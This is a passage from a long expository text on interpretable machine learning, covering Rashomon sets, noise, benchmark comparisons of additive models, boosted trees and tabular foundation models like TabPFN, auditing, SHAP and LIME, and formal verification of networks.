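The distance between two models can be measured as the share of cases on which their predictions differ. If two models differ on 2% of cases, their error rates can differ by at most 2 points, so the second assumption holds automatically. For example, if the best complex model has an error of 28% and the margin is 3 points, any model with an error of up to 31% is good. If every good complex model also has a simple neighbour within 2%, the best model's neighbour has an error of at most 30%, so it belongs to the set of good models.

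A larger set guarantees more simple models. If ten complex models each have an error of 29% or less, and any two of them differ on more than 4% of cases, the set contains at least ten simple models. Each complex model has a simple neighbour that differs from it on at most 2% of cases, so the neighbour's error is at most 31%. No two complex models can share a neighbour, because they would then differ from each other on at most 4% of cases.

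In this example, closeness alone guarantees the first simple model, and the size of the set determines how many more there are. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether simple models come close to the good complex ones. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, 2024) consider this reasonable for tabular data. They point out that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and that a single deeper tree can reproduce any boosted model (a black box that adds up many small trees). But that tree may be far too large to read, so closeness to a readable tree remains an assumption. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

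Researchers looked for indirect evidence by fitting five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees, to 38 public datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio separately, by sampling decision trees with seven levels. Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods' accuracies were within about 5 percentage points of each other, and each method did about as well on held-out cases as on training cases. The methods sometimes also performed alike when the ratio was small. The ratio also depends on how the researcher defines the class of models, because adding many irrelevant models makes it smaller without removing any good ones.

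Practitioners can use this result as a quick first check. If several very different methods perform about equally well, it is probably worth searching for a simple model. But the result is only a correlation, so the search may still fail.

Training errors are also more reliable when the class of models is small. With 1,000 training cases and a class of 10,000 models, a standard bound gives a 95% chance that every model's training error is within 8 points of its true error. For the 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees, the same bound allows a gap of 15 points. These are worst-case limits, and actual gaps are usually smaller.

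### How noise enlarges the set

An outcome is noisy if people with identical recorded inputs can have different outcomes. Two defendants may have the same age and criminal record, but only one finds a job and stays out of trouble. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that such noise leads to simple models in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, its error rises to 26%. The variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
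2. Because of this variability, training error becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases, and flexible models overfit more.
3. An analyst notices the overfitting on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. A larger fraction of the simpler class is good, so an even simpler model may also do well.

Semenova and colleagues proved the first step for several kinds of noise and supported the second with a bound on the gap between training and true error. For the third, they added noise to four real datasets and found that the best depth for a CART tree decreased. They proved the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also calculated the Rashomon ratio on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

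The third step depends on what the analyst does, and "simpler" is relative. With boosted trees, for instance, more noise reduced the best number of trees, but a model with fewer trees may still be a black box. The second step is strongest for small data, because the bound on the gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. A hundred times as many cases would make the bound about ten times smaller.

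Noise also has a more direct effect that does not depend on the analyst. If chance reverses a fraction $\rho$ of the outcomes, a model with error $e$ ends up with error

$$e' = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

Suppose a complex model is wrong in 10% of cases and a simple one in 14%. With $\rho = 0.2$, their errors rise to 26% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so with a margin of 3 points the simple model now belongs to the Rashomon set, even though its predictions have become worse. In experiments on 12 datasets, Semenova and colleagues reversed up to 25% of the outcomes at random, and the number of trees in the set increased on average.

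They also proved that noise in the inputs increases the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. But they say the evidence for a general link between noise and larger sets is mostly experimental.

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* that Rashomon sets built from noisy data tend to contain simpler models than those built from clean data. Noise also increases the number of inputs that are good enough to build a model on. Boner and colleagues' slides list decision trees with only 4 to 10 leaves that match black-box models on eight recidivism and credit datasets.

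Noise alone does not guarantee that a small tree will come close to the best model. In an artificial example, a disease depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, with every combination equally common. The risk is 80% if an odd number of the conditions are present and 20% otherwise. The outcomes are so noisy that even a perfect model would be right only 80% of the time. But a tree that checks nine or fewer of the conditions would be right only half the time, because an unchecked condition is equally likely to make the total odd or even. A tree that checks all ten needs 1,024 leaves. No small tree comes close to the best model here, so the closeness assumption fails. Real medical risks rarely follow this kind of pattern, but the theorems do not rule it out.

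### Ties on a test set

In practice, researchers often conclude that a simple model is as good as a black box because their scores on a test set are similar. Suppose a simple model is right in 700 of 1,000 test cases. The standard error of its accuracy, which measures how much the figure would typically vary between test sets of this size, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

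or about 1.4 percentage points. Another model whose accuracy is within 1.4 points of 70% is therefore hard to tell apart from it.

Testing both models on the same cases can make the comparison more precise, because only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a black box is right in 714 of the 1,000 cases, correcting 107 of the simple model's mistakes but making 93 new ones. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The standard error of the difference is again about 1.4 percentage points, but it would be about 0.7 if the models differed on only 50 cases instead of 200.

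The models' true error rates may differ despite this tie. The black box's advantage could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to 4.2 points. If the true advantage is 1.4 points, a court system that makes 100,000 predictions would make 1,400 more mistakes with the simple model. A test on 100,000 cases would reduce the standard error to 0.14 points and easily detect that difference, but few medical or criminal-justice datasets are that large.

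A Rashomon set has the same weakness. With a margin of 2 points, models count as equally good even if one really is 2 points worse. Some models also get into the set, or miss it, by luck. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) presents a theorem that the set is likely to include every model that is good for the whole population if the researcher widens the margin by an amount that depends on the sample size. The wider margin also lets in more models that are not good for the whole population.

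The theory does not rule out a loss of 1 or 2 points. Whether such a loss matters depends on the decision. A hospital might accept it in return for a score that nurses can check.

### What the theorems do not cover

A good simple model can be hard to find even when theory proves that one exists. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on large problems. Listing the entire Rashomon set is harder still. With earlier methods, the work per good tree could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Heile and colleagues' program, PRAXIS, avoids this by quickly estimating how good each partly built tree could become and abandoning the unpromising ones. In their tests, it was orders of magnitude faster than earlier programs and found almost all of the good trees. A modified version provably finds every good rule list. However, PRAXIS's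 running time still grows with the size of the Rashomon set, which may contain millions of trees.

In the theorems, "simple" refers to a smaller class of models or to fewer leaves or terms, not to whether people can understand the model. The fall score would still count as simple if anonymous codes replaced its questions.

The noise argument also does not apply to explaining an existing black box. Rudin and colleagues point out that a fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so its predictions contain no noise and a simpler imitation will usually lose accuracy. An equally accurate simple model may therefore be able to replace a black box even when no simple model can imitate it.

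Rudin observes that if a picture contains a chair, it always contains a chair, so the correct label for an image is nearly certain and noise does not force anyone to use a simpler model. She uses this to explain why complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks but "haven't made a dent" in many noisy ones. Noise limits the accuracy of every model, but it does not by itself guarantee that a simple model will reach that limit.

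Even when data has no noise, many good models can exist if the categories are easy to separate. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that on two easy image datasets, every network in the pool of trained models was within a small margin of the best. But those models were all neural networks, so the result doesn't show that a readable model would do as well. A short list of rules about single pixels is unlikely to perform nearly as well as a good network.

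The same problem applies to text. Rudin counts language as noise-free, which fits a task such as identifying a document's language but poorly describes predicting the next word, since many words could follow most sentences. The obstacle there is closeness, because a single word means little without its context. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a readable substitute for a language model, although they do not rule one out.

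### When good models disagree

A drawback of having many good models is that equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. Suppose two models are each 70% accurate on 1,000 defendants, so each is wrong about 300. Their predictions all agree if they are wrong about the same 300, but they disagree about 600 defendants if their errors don't overlap.

Semenova and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an upper limit on the average disagreement between the different patterns of predictions in a Rashomon set. If the set includes models within 1 point of the best model's error, the limit is about 45% of cases when that error is 30%, and about 13% when it is 5%. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but noise allows for conflicting predictions as well as simple models.

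Rudin and colleagues display the 1,365 best small decision trees for the Florida records behind the COMPAS debate. A county could defend its choice of any of these trees by pointing to its accuracy, but for some defendants the prediction would depend on which tree it chose. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this arbitrariness and notes that it has other sources, such as which cases happened to be in the training data. Its main theoretical result is a lower bound on the average consistency of the predictions. Even when average consistency is high, the models can be evenly split on some individuals.

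Good models can also differ in which inputs they use. Rudin and colleagues compared models that predict loan defaults from 23 facts about a person's credit history. To measure how much a model relies on an input, they scrambled that input's values and recorded how much the model's loss increased:

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of credit limit in use |
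|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The share of credit in use is the most important of the three inputs in the logistic regression, but an auditor who read only the additive model might conclude that it has no bearing on default. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since inputs in a credit history overlap. Even so, reading one model shows how that model works, but not which inputs matter in the data or how the lender's other candidate models would treat an applicant.

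Listing the whole set lets an auditor check more. Rudin and colleagues suggest calculating the highest and lowest predictions that any good model would give a particular person. An auditor could also search the list to test a lender's claim that no fairer model is equally accurate. The search covers only the chosen model class and margin, so a fairer model might still exist outside them.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, propose that regulators examine the Rashomon set, the set of good models, rather than a single model. If someone learns to trick one model by changing a few inputs, its owner can switch to another that relies on different inputs. But sharing many different trees reveals much more about the people in the training data than sharing one small tree, which reveals little. On the COMPAS data, Hsu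 and colleagues found that more varied collections of trees resisted such tricks better but made the training records easier to reconstruct.

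## Accuracy compared across many datasets

Researchers estimate how often a readable model matches a black box's accuracy in practice by fitting both kinds of model to many real datasets and comparing their errors. The theorems about noisy data do not show how often this happens.

Until recently, such comparisons supported using logistic regression in medicine and boosted trees for tables in general. A 2019 systematic review, cited in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026), found that machine-learning methods predicted medical outcomes no better than logistic regression. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites several broad comparisons in which boosted trees, long the default choice for tables, beat neural networks designed for them. These results are not evidence against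 readable models, because boosted trees and neural networks are both black boxes.

### Interpretable models against one another

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from a public collection. The outcome is a number, such as a price, in 137 of the datasets and a yes or no in the other 79. They trained each model on half of the cases, used a quarter to choose its settings and tested it on the last quarter, then repeated this with different splits.

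The researchers used $R^2$ to score the nine methods that predict numbers. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. EBMs ranked first. The next three were symbolic regression, an additive model whose curves come from small neural networks, and a regression that includes squares and products of the inputs. Plain linear models and single decision trees did worse. The difference in $R^2$ between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant, so a short equation often predicted about as well as a sum of curves.

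The researchers also trained models on data that left out a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the highest values, and tested them on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and the neural additive model remained the best three.

Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets but less well on larger ones, and giving the program more time did not help. Its equations stayed very short no matter how many cases it had, so Billa and colleagues blame the rule that chooses among candidate formulas, which may penalize length too heavily for the equations to capture finer patterns.

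For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, an old method, was clearly the worst, but the researchers could not reliably rank the rest. They also tried to predict which method would be most accurate from a dataset's size, number of inputs, noise and balance of outcomes, which worked for numerical outcomes but not for yes-or-no ones. A hospital that wants to predict whether patients will fall therefore has to try several methods, because it cannot choose the best one from these characteristics of its data.

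Searching for a shorter model takes more computing. GOSDT, a program that looks for the best small decision tree, took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree-building program. Its trees were smaller and slightly less accurate. Each model had at most five minutes for its final training, so the extra time is minor for a court or hospital that will use one model for years. It matters more to a company that retrains its models every hour.

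### Additive models against black boxes

Billa and colleagues tested no black boxes, so their ranking does not show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs in all, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This refutes the claim that only black boxes can be accurate, but black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average, or much more accurate on a few datasets.

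*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared methods on ten datasets from healthcare, criminal justice, finance and retail, with 500 to 250,000 cases each. EBMs and a version of boosted trees were among the three best methods on average. The four best additive models had average AUCs within about 0.002 of one another, so a user could choose between them by how easy their curves were to read.

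*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pooled the results of 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, although this advantage narrowed over time. Billa and colleagues point out that researchers often run such comparisons to introduce a new method and may unintentionally favour it. Boosted trees would have been stronger competitors than ordinary neural networks, which they usually beat on tabular data.

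### How a tabular foundation model makes a prediction

Tabular foundation models are now the strongest challenge to the idea that simple models suffice on small data. The best known is TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs. An ordinary neural network learns from the hospital's own patients, and with only a few hundred of them it easily overfits. TabPFN's developers instead train a network once, on millions of artificial tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report published in May, describes how a program makes each table:

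1. It picks a number of rows and columns and draws a random diagram of which variables influence which others.
2. It fills in random values for the variables that nothing influences, then calculates the rest from them with randomly chosen formulas and some noise.
3. It makes one variable the outcome and some of the others the inputs.

During training, the network receives the outcomes for some rows of a table and learns to predict the rest. After training, its weights stay fixed. For example, a hospital can give the network its table of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's details. The network then returns the new patient's risk, much as a language model continues a text it wasn't trained on.

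This helps with small data because the network has learned which patterns are plausible. Suppose that the artificial tables came in only two equally common kinds. In one, 40% of patients who take sleeping pills fall, and in the other, 10% do. A hospital has three such patients, of whom two fell. The raw rate is 67%, but three patients are weak evidence. Outcomes like these have a probability of $0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 0.096$ in the first kind of table and $0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ in the second, so the hospital's table is of the first kind with a probability of $0.096/0.105$, or 91%. The best prediction for the next patient is

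$$0.91 \times 40\% + 0.09 \times 10\% \approx 37\%$$

TabPFN never carries out this calculation explicitly, but a network that predicted perfectly on the artificial tables would give the same answers as this kind of calculation over every mechanism that could have produced them. If real patients follow a pattern that is rare in the artificial tables, the same training can lead TabPFN to make wrong predictions.

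The last step of TabPFN-3 looks surprisingly readable. For a yes-or-no outcome, it calculates

$$p = \sum_{n} \alpha_n y_n$$

where $y_n$ is 1 if past patient $n$ had the outcome and 0 otherwise, and the weights $\alpha_n$ add up to 1. (The full model averages several such sums.) If four past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first and third fell, the predicted risk is 60%. A doctor could in principle look up which past patients counted most. But the weights depend on a comparison of long lists of numbers that the network has computed from the table, and TabPFN-3 has 53 million weights of its own. Reading one per second would take about 20 months, so the model is a black box even though it is tiny by the standards of language models.

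Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows. The model beat each of three leading boosted-tree programs in over 80% of comparisons, even though the programs had been tuned to each dataset and combined several models. It also ranked first on average over the 274 datasets of another benchmark, TALENT. On 13 larger datasets, with up to a million rows, it beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs sells access to its models and chose the 13 larger datasets itself. Four of TabArena's seven authors also contributed to TabPFN-3, but none of TALENT's did. A win rate counts a victory by 0.001 the same as one by 0.1, so it does not show how much accuracy a user would gain.

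These models may not need all their complexity. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the main layers in each of eight models with a single linear formula. The median loss of AUC was at most 0.002. TabFM, a newer model than TabPFN-3, still beat every other complete model after losing half its layers. With only one layer left, the worst average loss among six of the models was 0.128, on a dataset whose outcome follows a logical rule about the inputs. Most tables therefore seem to contain few patterns that need many layers of calculation, which is encouraging for simple models. But the shortened networks are still unreadable, because the formula combines internal numbers that have no names.

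### Loans

Baesens and colleagues tested how well 33 methods predicted which borrowers would default, using 14 datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 loans each. They tuned the conventional methods but used the foundation models as supplied. They then repeated the test with fewer loans, and with most of the defaults removed. The table shows average AUCs for TabPFN-3, the boosted-tree program CatBoost and logistic regression.

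| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data (14 datasets) | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| 750 loans from each (9 datasets) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default (6 datasets) | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default (6 datasets) | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by 0.023 with 750 loans but by only 0.009 with 30,000, so its training on artificial tables helped most when real data were scarce. Scarce data also hurt CatBoost more than logistic regression. The two were almost level with 750 loans, and logistic regression was slightly ahead when defaults were very rare. However, the small samples all came from large datasets, so the results might differ for a bank's naturally small portfolio of unusual loans.

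Baesens and colleagues treated any gap of up to 0.01 as practically zero. By that standard, they estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two are equivalent. They estimated an 87% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression.

The gap was much wider in predicting how much of a loan the bank would lose after a default. Over seven datasets, the average $R^2$ was 0.537 for TabPFN-3, 0.487 for CatBoost and 0.343 for linear regression. With only 130 loans from each of four datasets, the figures were 0.449, 0.325 and 0.169. Banks often recover either nearly all of a defaulted loan or nearly none of it, and linear regression represents this pattern poorly because its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs.

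These results overstate the accuracy lost to interpretability in one respect, because the only reasonably strong readable models in the comparison were linear. It included no EBM or other modern additive model. The gap of 0.05 between TabPFN-3 and logistic regression is therefore the loss from using a linear model. If an additive model did as well as CatBoost, as Kruschel and colleagues' results suggest it often would, it would trail TabPFN-3 by about 0.014. The logistic regressions were also not always readable, because the researchers compressed the inputs of any dataset with more than 99 of them into unnamed combinations.

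### Patients

The evidence from medicine is less favourable to foundation models. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5, an older version than TabPFN-3, with 12 established methods on 12 tasks, such as predicting whether a patient with bowel cancer would survive for five years. The datasets ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN had a higher AUC than the best established method on two tasks and a lower one on ten, but most of the differences were no larger than 0.02. TabPFN also took more than five times as long to run.

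The comparison put TabPFN at a disadvantage because its opponent on each task was whichever of the 12 methods had scored highest. Suppose all 12 had a true AUC of 0.80 and chance typically moved each measurement by 0.01. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 12 scores would average about 0.816. The methods were tested on the same patients, so their errors are partly correlated and the advantage is smaller, but it could still account for some of TabPFN's narrow defeats. The researchers add that TabPFN could not make full use of their largest datasets.

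Among the established methods, boosted trees came first in 11 of the 12 comparisons and a random forest in the other. Logistic regression and a single decision tree, which are readable models, were included but never came first. The results therefore don't show that readable models are as good as black boxes, only that one kind of black box did about as well as another.

Shaktah and colleagues cite 21 earlier clinical studies of TabPFN, of which seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established methods and seven had mixed results. The studies prepared their data and tuned their models differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

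In a small study, large gaps in accuracy between models can be due to chance. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used ten inputs to predict which of 91 patients would develop cognitive impairment. TabPFN's AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.787 for a random forest and 0.728 for logistic regression. But the plausible range for TabPFN's AUC ran from 0.709 to 0.889, which includes both other figures. Only 45 patients developed the impairment, or 4.5 for each input, which is less than half the usual minimum for a regression.

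One of the ten inputs was the time between the two visits that the researchers compared. For patients who became impaired, the second visit was the one at which doctors first recorded the impairment, and for the others it was the last visit on file. The interval may therefore have contained a clue to the outcome, which all three models could have used. On patients from a separate study, TabPFN's AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.742, a loss nearly as large as its original lead over logistic regression.

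### Calibration against known risks

Calibration is harder to measure than ranking because nobody knows a real patient's true risk. If a model predicts a 20% risk and the patient stays well, the prediction may have been right or far too high. Ebrahim avoided this problem by simulating patients with known true risks. Ebrahim also registered the methods and the criteria for success before the main run.

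The 48 core scenarios combined four shapes of relationship between inputs and risk, three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four sample sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients). Ebrahim compared three foundation models, including TabPFN-3.5, the successor to TabPFN-3, with a logistic regression designed to stay stable when events are few. The main measure was the average distance between predicted and true risks, after some smoothing. Ebrahim treated two models as equivalent if their average distances differed by less than 1 percentage point, or 0.3 points when the event rate was 3%. The table compares the foundation models with the regression.

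| Model | Equivalent | Better | Worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TabICLv2 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Foundation models were better calibrated than a readable regression only in scenarios with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. Otherwise, the regression was about as well calibrated as the newest black-box models.

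However, the margins were so wide that in 12 of the 48 scenarios, even the true risks would have counted as equivalent to the regression's predictions. Ebrahim also drew 1,000 further scenarios at random, and the tie seen in the core scenarios did not hold in all of them. Depending on the model, the foundation model was better calibrated than the regression by more than the margin in 25% to 38% of these scenarios, and it was never worse by more than the margin.

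In the simulation, readable models also had calibration problems on very small samples. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, the regression's typical calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, so its predicted risks were too extreme. An additive model with smooth curves had the worst calibration of any method at 200 patients. Its predictions were off by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for the regression. This model was not an EBM, but any model that fits a flexible curve to each input needs enough cases to determine the curves' shapes.

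The amount of data mattered more than the choice between the regression and TabPFN-3.5. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its average risk, intercept and slope were all close to the truth. With 3,000 patients, the regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples when the event rate was 10% or 30%, but in only 35% to 50% when it was 3%. TabICLv2 met it much less often.

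In tests on four real clinical datasets, no model stayed calibrated when the event rate changed from one population to another. Adjusting the predictions with data from 500 local patients largely fixed this. In the simulation, though, adjusting a model built on 500 patients with data from only 100 new ones made it worse, so a small hospital may not have enough patients to correct a model built elsewhere.

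### When a gap in AUC changes decisions

For yes-or-no outcomes on ordinary tabular data, a good additive model is often about as accurate as boosted trees. The best foundation models add perhaps 0.01 to 0.02 of AUC in credit, and more when data are scarce, but so far they have shown no consistent gain in medicine. The accuracy gap becomes large enough to matter when the interpretable model is linear and the real relationship is not, as with losses on defaulted loans.

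What a gap is worth depends on the decision. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 2,200 of them from people who would default, and rejects the riskiest 2,000. If the scores of defaulters and other borrowers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUCs from the credit comparison translate into these results:

| Model | AUC | Defaulters among the 2,000 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.500 | 440 |
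| Logistic regression | 0.715 | about 880 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | about 960 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | about 1,000 |

Replacing CatBoost with TabPFN-3 would catch about 40 more defaulters, and replacing logistic regression with it would catch about 120 more. A large bank would probably consider either improvement worth having. A lender with 500 applications would catch two more defaulters by replacing CatBoost and six more by replacing logistic regression, and might prefer a formula its staff can check. The 0.01 limit that Baesens and colleagues used for practical equivalence does not account for these differences in scale.

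A higher AUC can also leave every decision unchanged. If a new model correctly reverses the order of two applicants whose risks are 2% and 3%, its AUC goes up, but a lender that rejects only applicants with risks above 30% will still accept both. Two models with the same AUC can disagree about many applicants near the cutoff.

Calibration errors can matter more than a small difference in how well models rank applicants. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 credit datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. On 10,000 loans, an error of 1.42 points means 142 more defaults than the bank expected. Baesens and colleagues consider this more important for a bank that uses the predicted risks to manage its reserves than for a lender that only ranks applicants. The bank could recalibrate TabPFN-3 if it had enough recent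 defaults of its own.

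## What an audit can find in a small model and in a large network

A lender or hospital that gives up a little accuracy for a readable model does so partly because the model is easier to audit. The auditor might be a regulator, a defendant's lawyer or the organisation's own staff, and usually wants to know five things:

- whether each input was correct and, if not, how much the mistake mattered;
- which inputs count, and in which direction;
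- what would have changed the outcome;
- whether the model ever does something it must not do;
- whether someone can repair a fault without causing new ones.

### Auditing a point score or an additive model

Anyone with the card for the fall score described earlier can answer all of these questions in minutes. If a nurse recorded sleeping pills by mistake for a patient with 3 points, the correct total is 2 and the risk is 12%, not 27%. Each item can only raise the risk, and a fourth point would have raised this patient's risk to 50%.

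Five yes-or-no questions allow only 32 kinds of patient, so an auditor can check them all. Suppose the hospital forbids rating anyone above 50% unless they have fallen before. The other four items total 4 points, which corresponds to a rating of exactly 50%, so the score can never break the rule. An auditor can trace the effects of a repair just as easily. If the eyesight question turns out to be unreliable, setting its points to zero changes the result only for the 16 kinds of patient with poor eyesight.

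An additive model takes longer to audit because it has a curve for each input and perhaps some grids for pairs of inputs. But the auditor can still read each contribution, and can add up the highest points of all the curves and grids to get an upper limit on any patient's total. Reading the contributions revealed the misleading asthma term in the pneumonia model, and experts could correct it without changing the other terms.

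These answers describe only the model. Stopping the sleeping pills would lower the patient's score by a point, but it might not make the patient less likely to fall.

Some of these checks are still possible with a large network. Anyone who can run the network can correct an input and see how the prediction changes. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the wrong answer on his COMPAS form, couldn't do this because the formula was secret.

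Rerunning the model becomes impractical when the auditor wants to know about all possible cases. Suppose a credit model has 23 inputs with ten possible values each. Changing one input of an applicant's record at a time takes 207 reruns, and changing two at a time takes 20,493 more. Covering every possible applicant would take 10²³ runs. A language model doesn't have a fixed list of inputs, since a user can word the same request in countless ways.

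### How SHAP and LIME can disagree

SHAP and LIME, the two best-known methods of post-hoc explanation, are meant to summarise a black box by rerunning it a limited number of times. Suppose a black box predicts a 50% risk of falling for confused patients who take sleeping pills, and 10% for everyone else. A fifth of patients are confused and, independently, half take the pills, so the average prediction is 14%. An auditor wants to know why one confused patient on sleeping pills got 50%.

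SHAP starts from the average prediction and adds the facts about the patient one at a time, in every possible order:

| Order | No facts | One fact | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion first | 14% | 30% | 50% |
| Pills first | 14% | 18% | 50% |

Confusion adds 16 points in the first order and 32 in the second, so SHAP gives it the average, 24. The pills add 20 and 4, for an average of 12.

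LIME generates cases similar to the patient and fits a weighted sum to the black box's predictions for them, counting the most similar cases most heavily. If only the closest cases count, it uses just the patient and generated patients who each differ in one respect. Removing either the confusion or the pills lowers the predicted risk from 50% to 10%, so LIME gives each of them 40 points.

SHAP's figure for confusion is twice its figure for the pills, while LIME's figures for the two are equal. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. An auditor who took SHAP's 12 points as the effect of stopping the pills would be wrong, because the prediction would fall by 40 points. LIME gives the correct figure for that change, but the sum of its two figures implies that removing both factors would lower the risk to −30%. An additive model with a pairwise term would show the whole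 rule as a grid with four cells.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) cites research by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues showing that explanation methods routinely disagree about which inputs drive a prediction. An organisation that dislikes the explanation from one method can therefore often get a different one from another method.

A dishonest owner can go further and build a model that hides its bias from an audit. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods test a model on invented cases, which often look unlike real ones. Using the Broward County records behind the COMPAS debate, the researchers built a program that judged real defendants by race alone but detected invented cases and judged those by an irrelevant input. LIME's explanations then cited the irrelevant input and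 not race. The deception worked less well on SHAP, but its explanations also gave race less importance.

Counting the program's decisions on real defendants by race would have exposed it, since they split exactly by race. The trick wouldn't work with a published point score, because the auditor reads the score itself. Race could affect the score only as an item on the list or through another item.

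### Rebuilding a black box from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer propose testing an explanation by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from it. This should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its inputs. They trained four kinds of black-box model on 13 real datasets. To test SHAP, they used it to explain a sample of training cases and averaged the results into one curve per input. They then predicted new cases by adding up the curves, fitting only the overall level. The table shows average AUCs for yes-or-no outcomes.

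| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's view that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An organisation could keep the more accurate black box, whose SHAP curves would contain nearly as much predictive information as the additive model.

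But these AUCs measure how well each predictor ranks people by their actual outcomes, not how closely it matches the black box. The predictors rebuilt from SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' outputs, and those rebuilt from LIME curves reproduced 54%. LIME's curves were too flat, and rescaling them raised its figure to 76%.

The missing fifth is important because a sum of separate curves cannot represent interactions, such as the one between confusion and sleeping pills. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining lead over the additive model to such interactions, so the SHAP curves leave out the main reason to use a black box. An organisation satisfied with a sum of curves could fit one directly, and those curves would be the model itself. Here, this gave a slightly higher AUC than summing the SHAP curves. Adding pairwise terms, as EBMs do, might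 have further narrowed the gap to the black boxes.

The test also provides little evidence about SHAP's explanation of a single case. SHAP's contributions always add up to the difference between that case's prediction and the average prediction, but invented contributions could add up to the same total. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their measure does not establish whether people can audit or contest a decision.

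Other measures of explanation quality may be worse. The researchers shuffled the values on each curve, which made the explanations worthless, and checked whether common measures rated them worse than the intact ones. One measure, called infidelity, rated the intact explanation better only 35% of the time. Two others, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, usually rated the shuffled one better.

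### Proving what a network cannot do

For some neural networks that nobody can read, a computer can still prove that a forbidden behaviour never occurs, using a method called formal verification. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied it to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units, takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and any nearby intruder, and advises either that there is no conflict or that the aircraft should turn.

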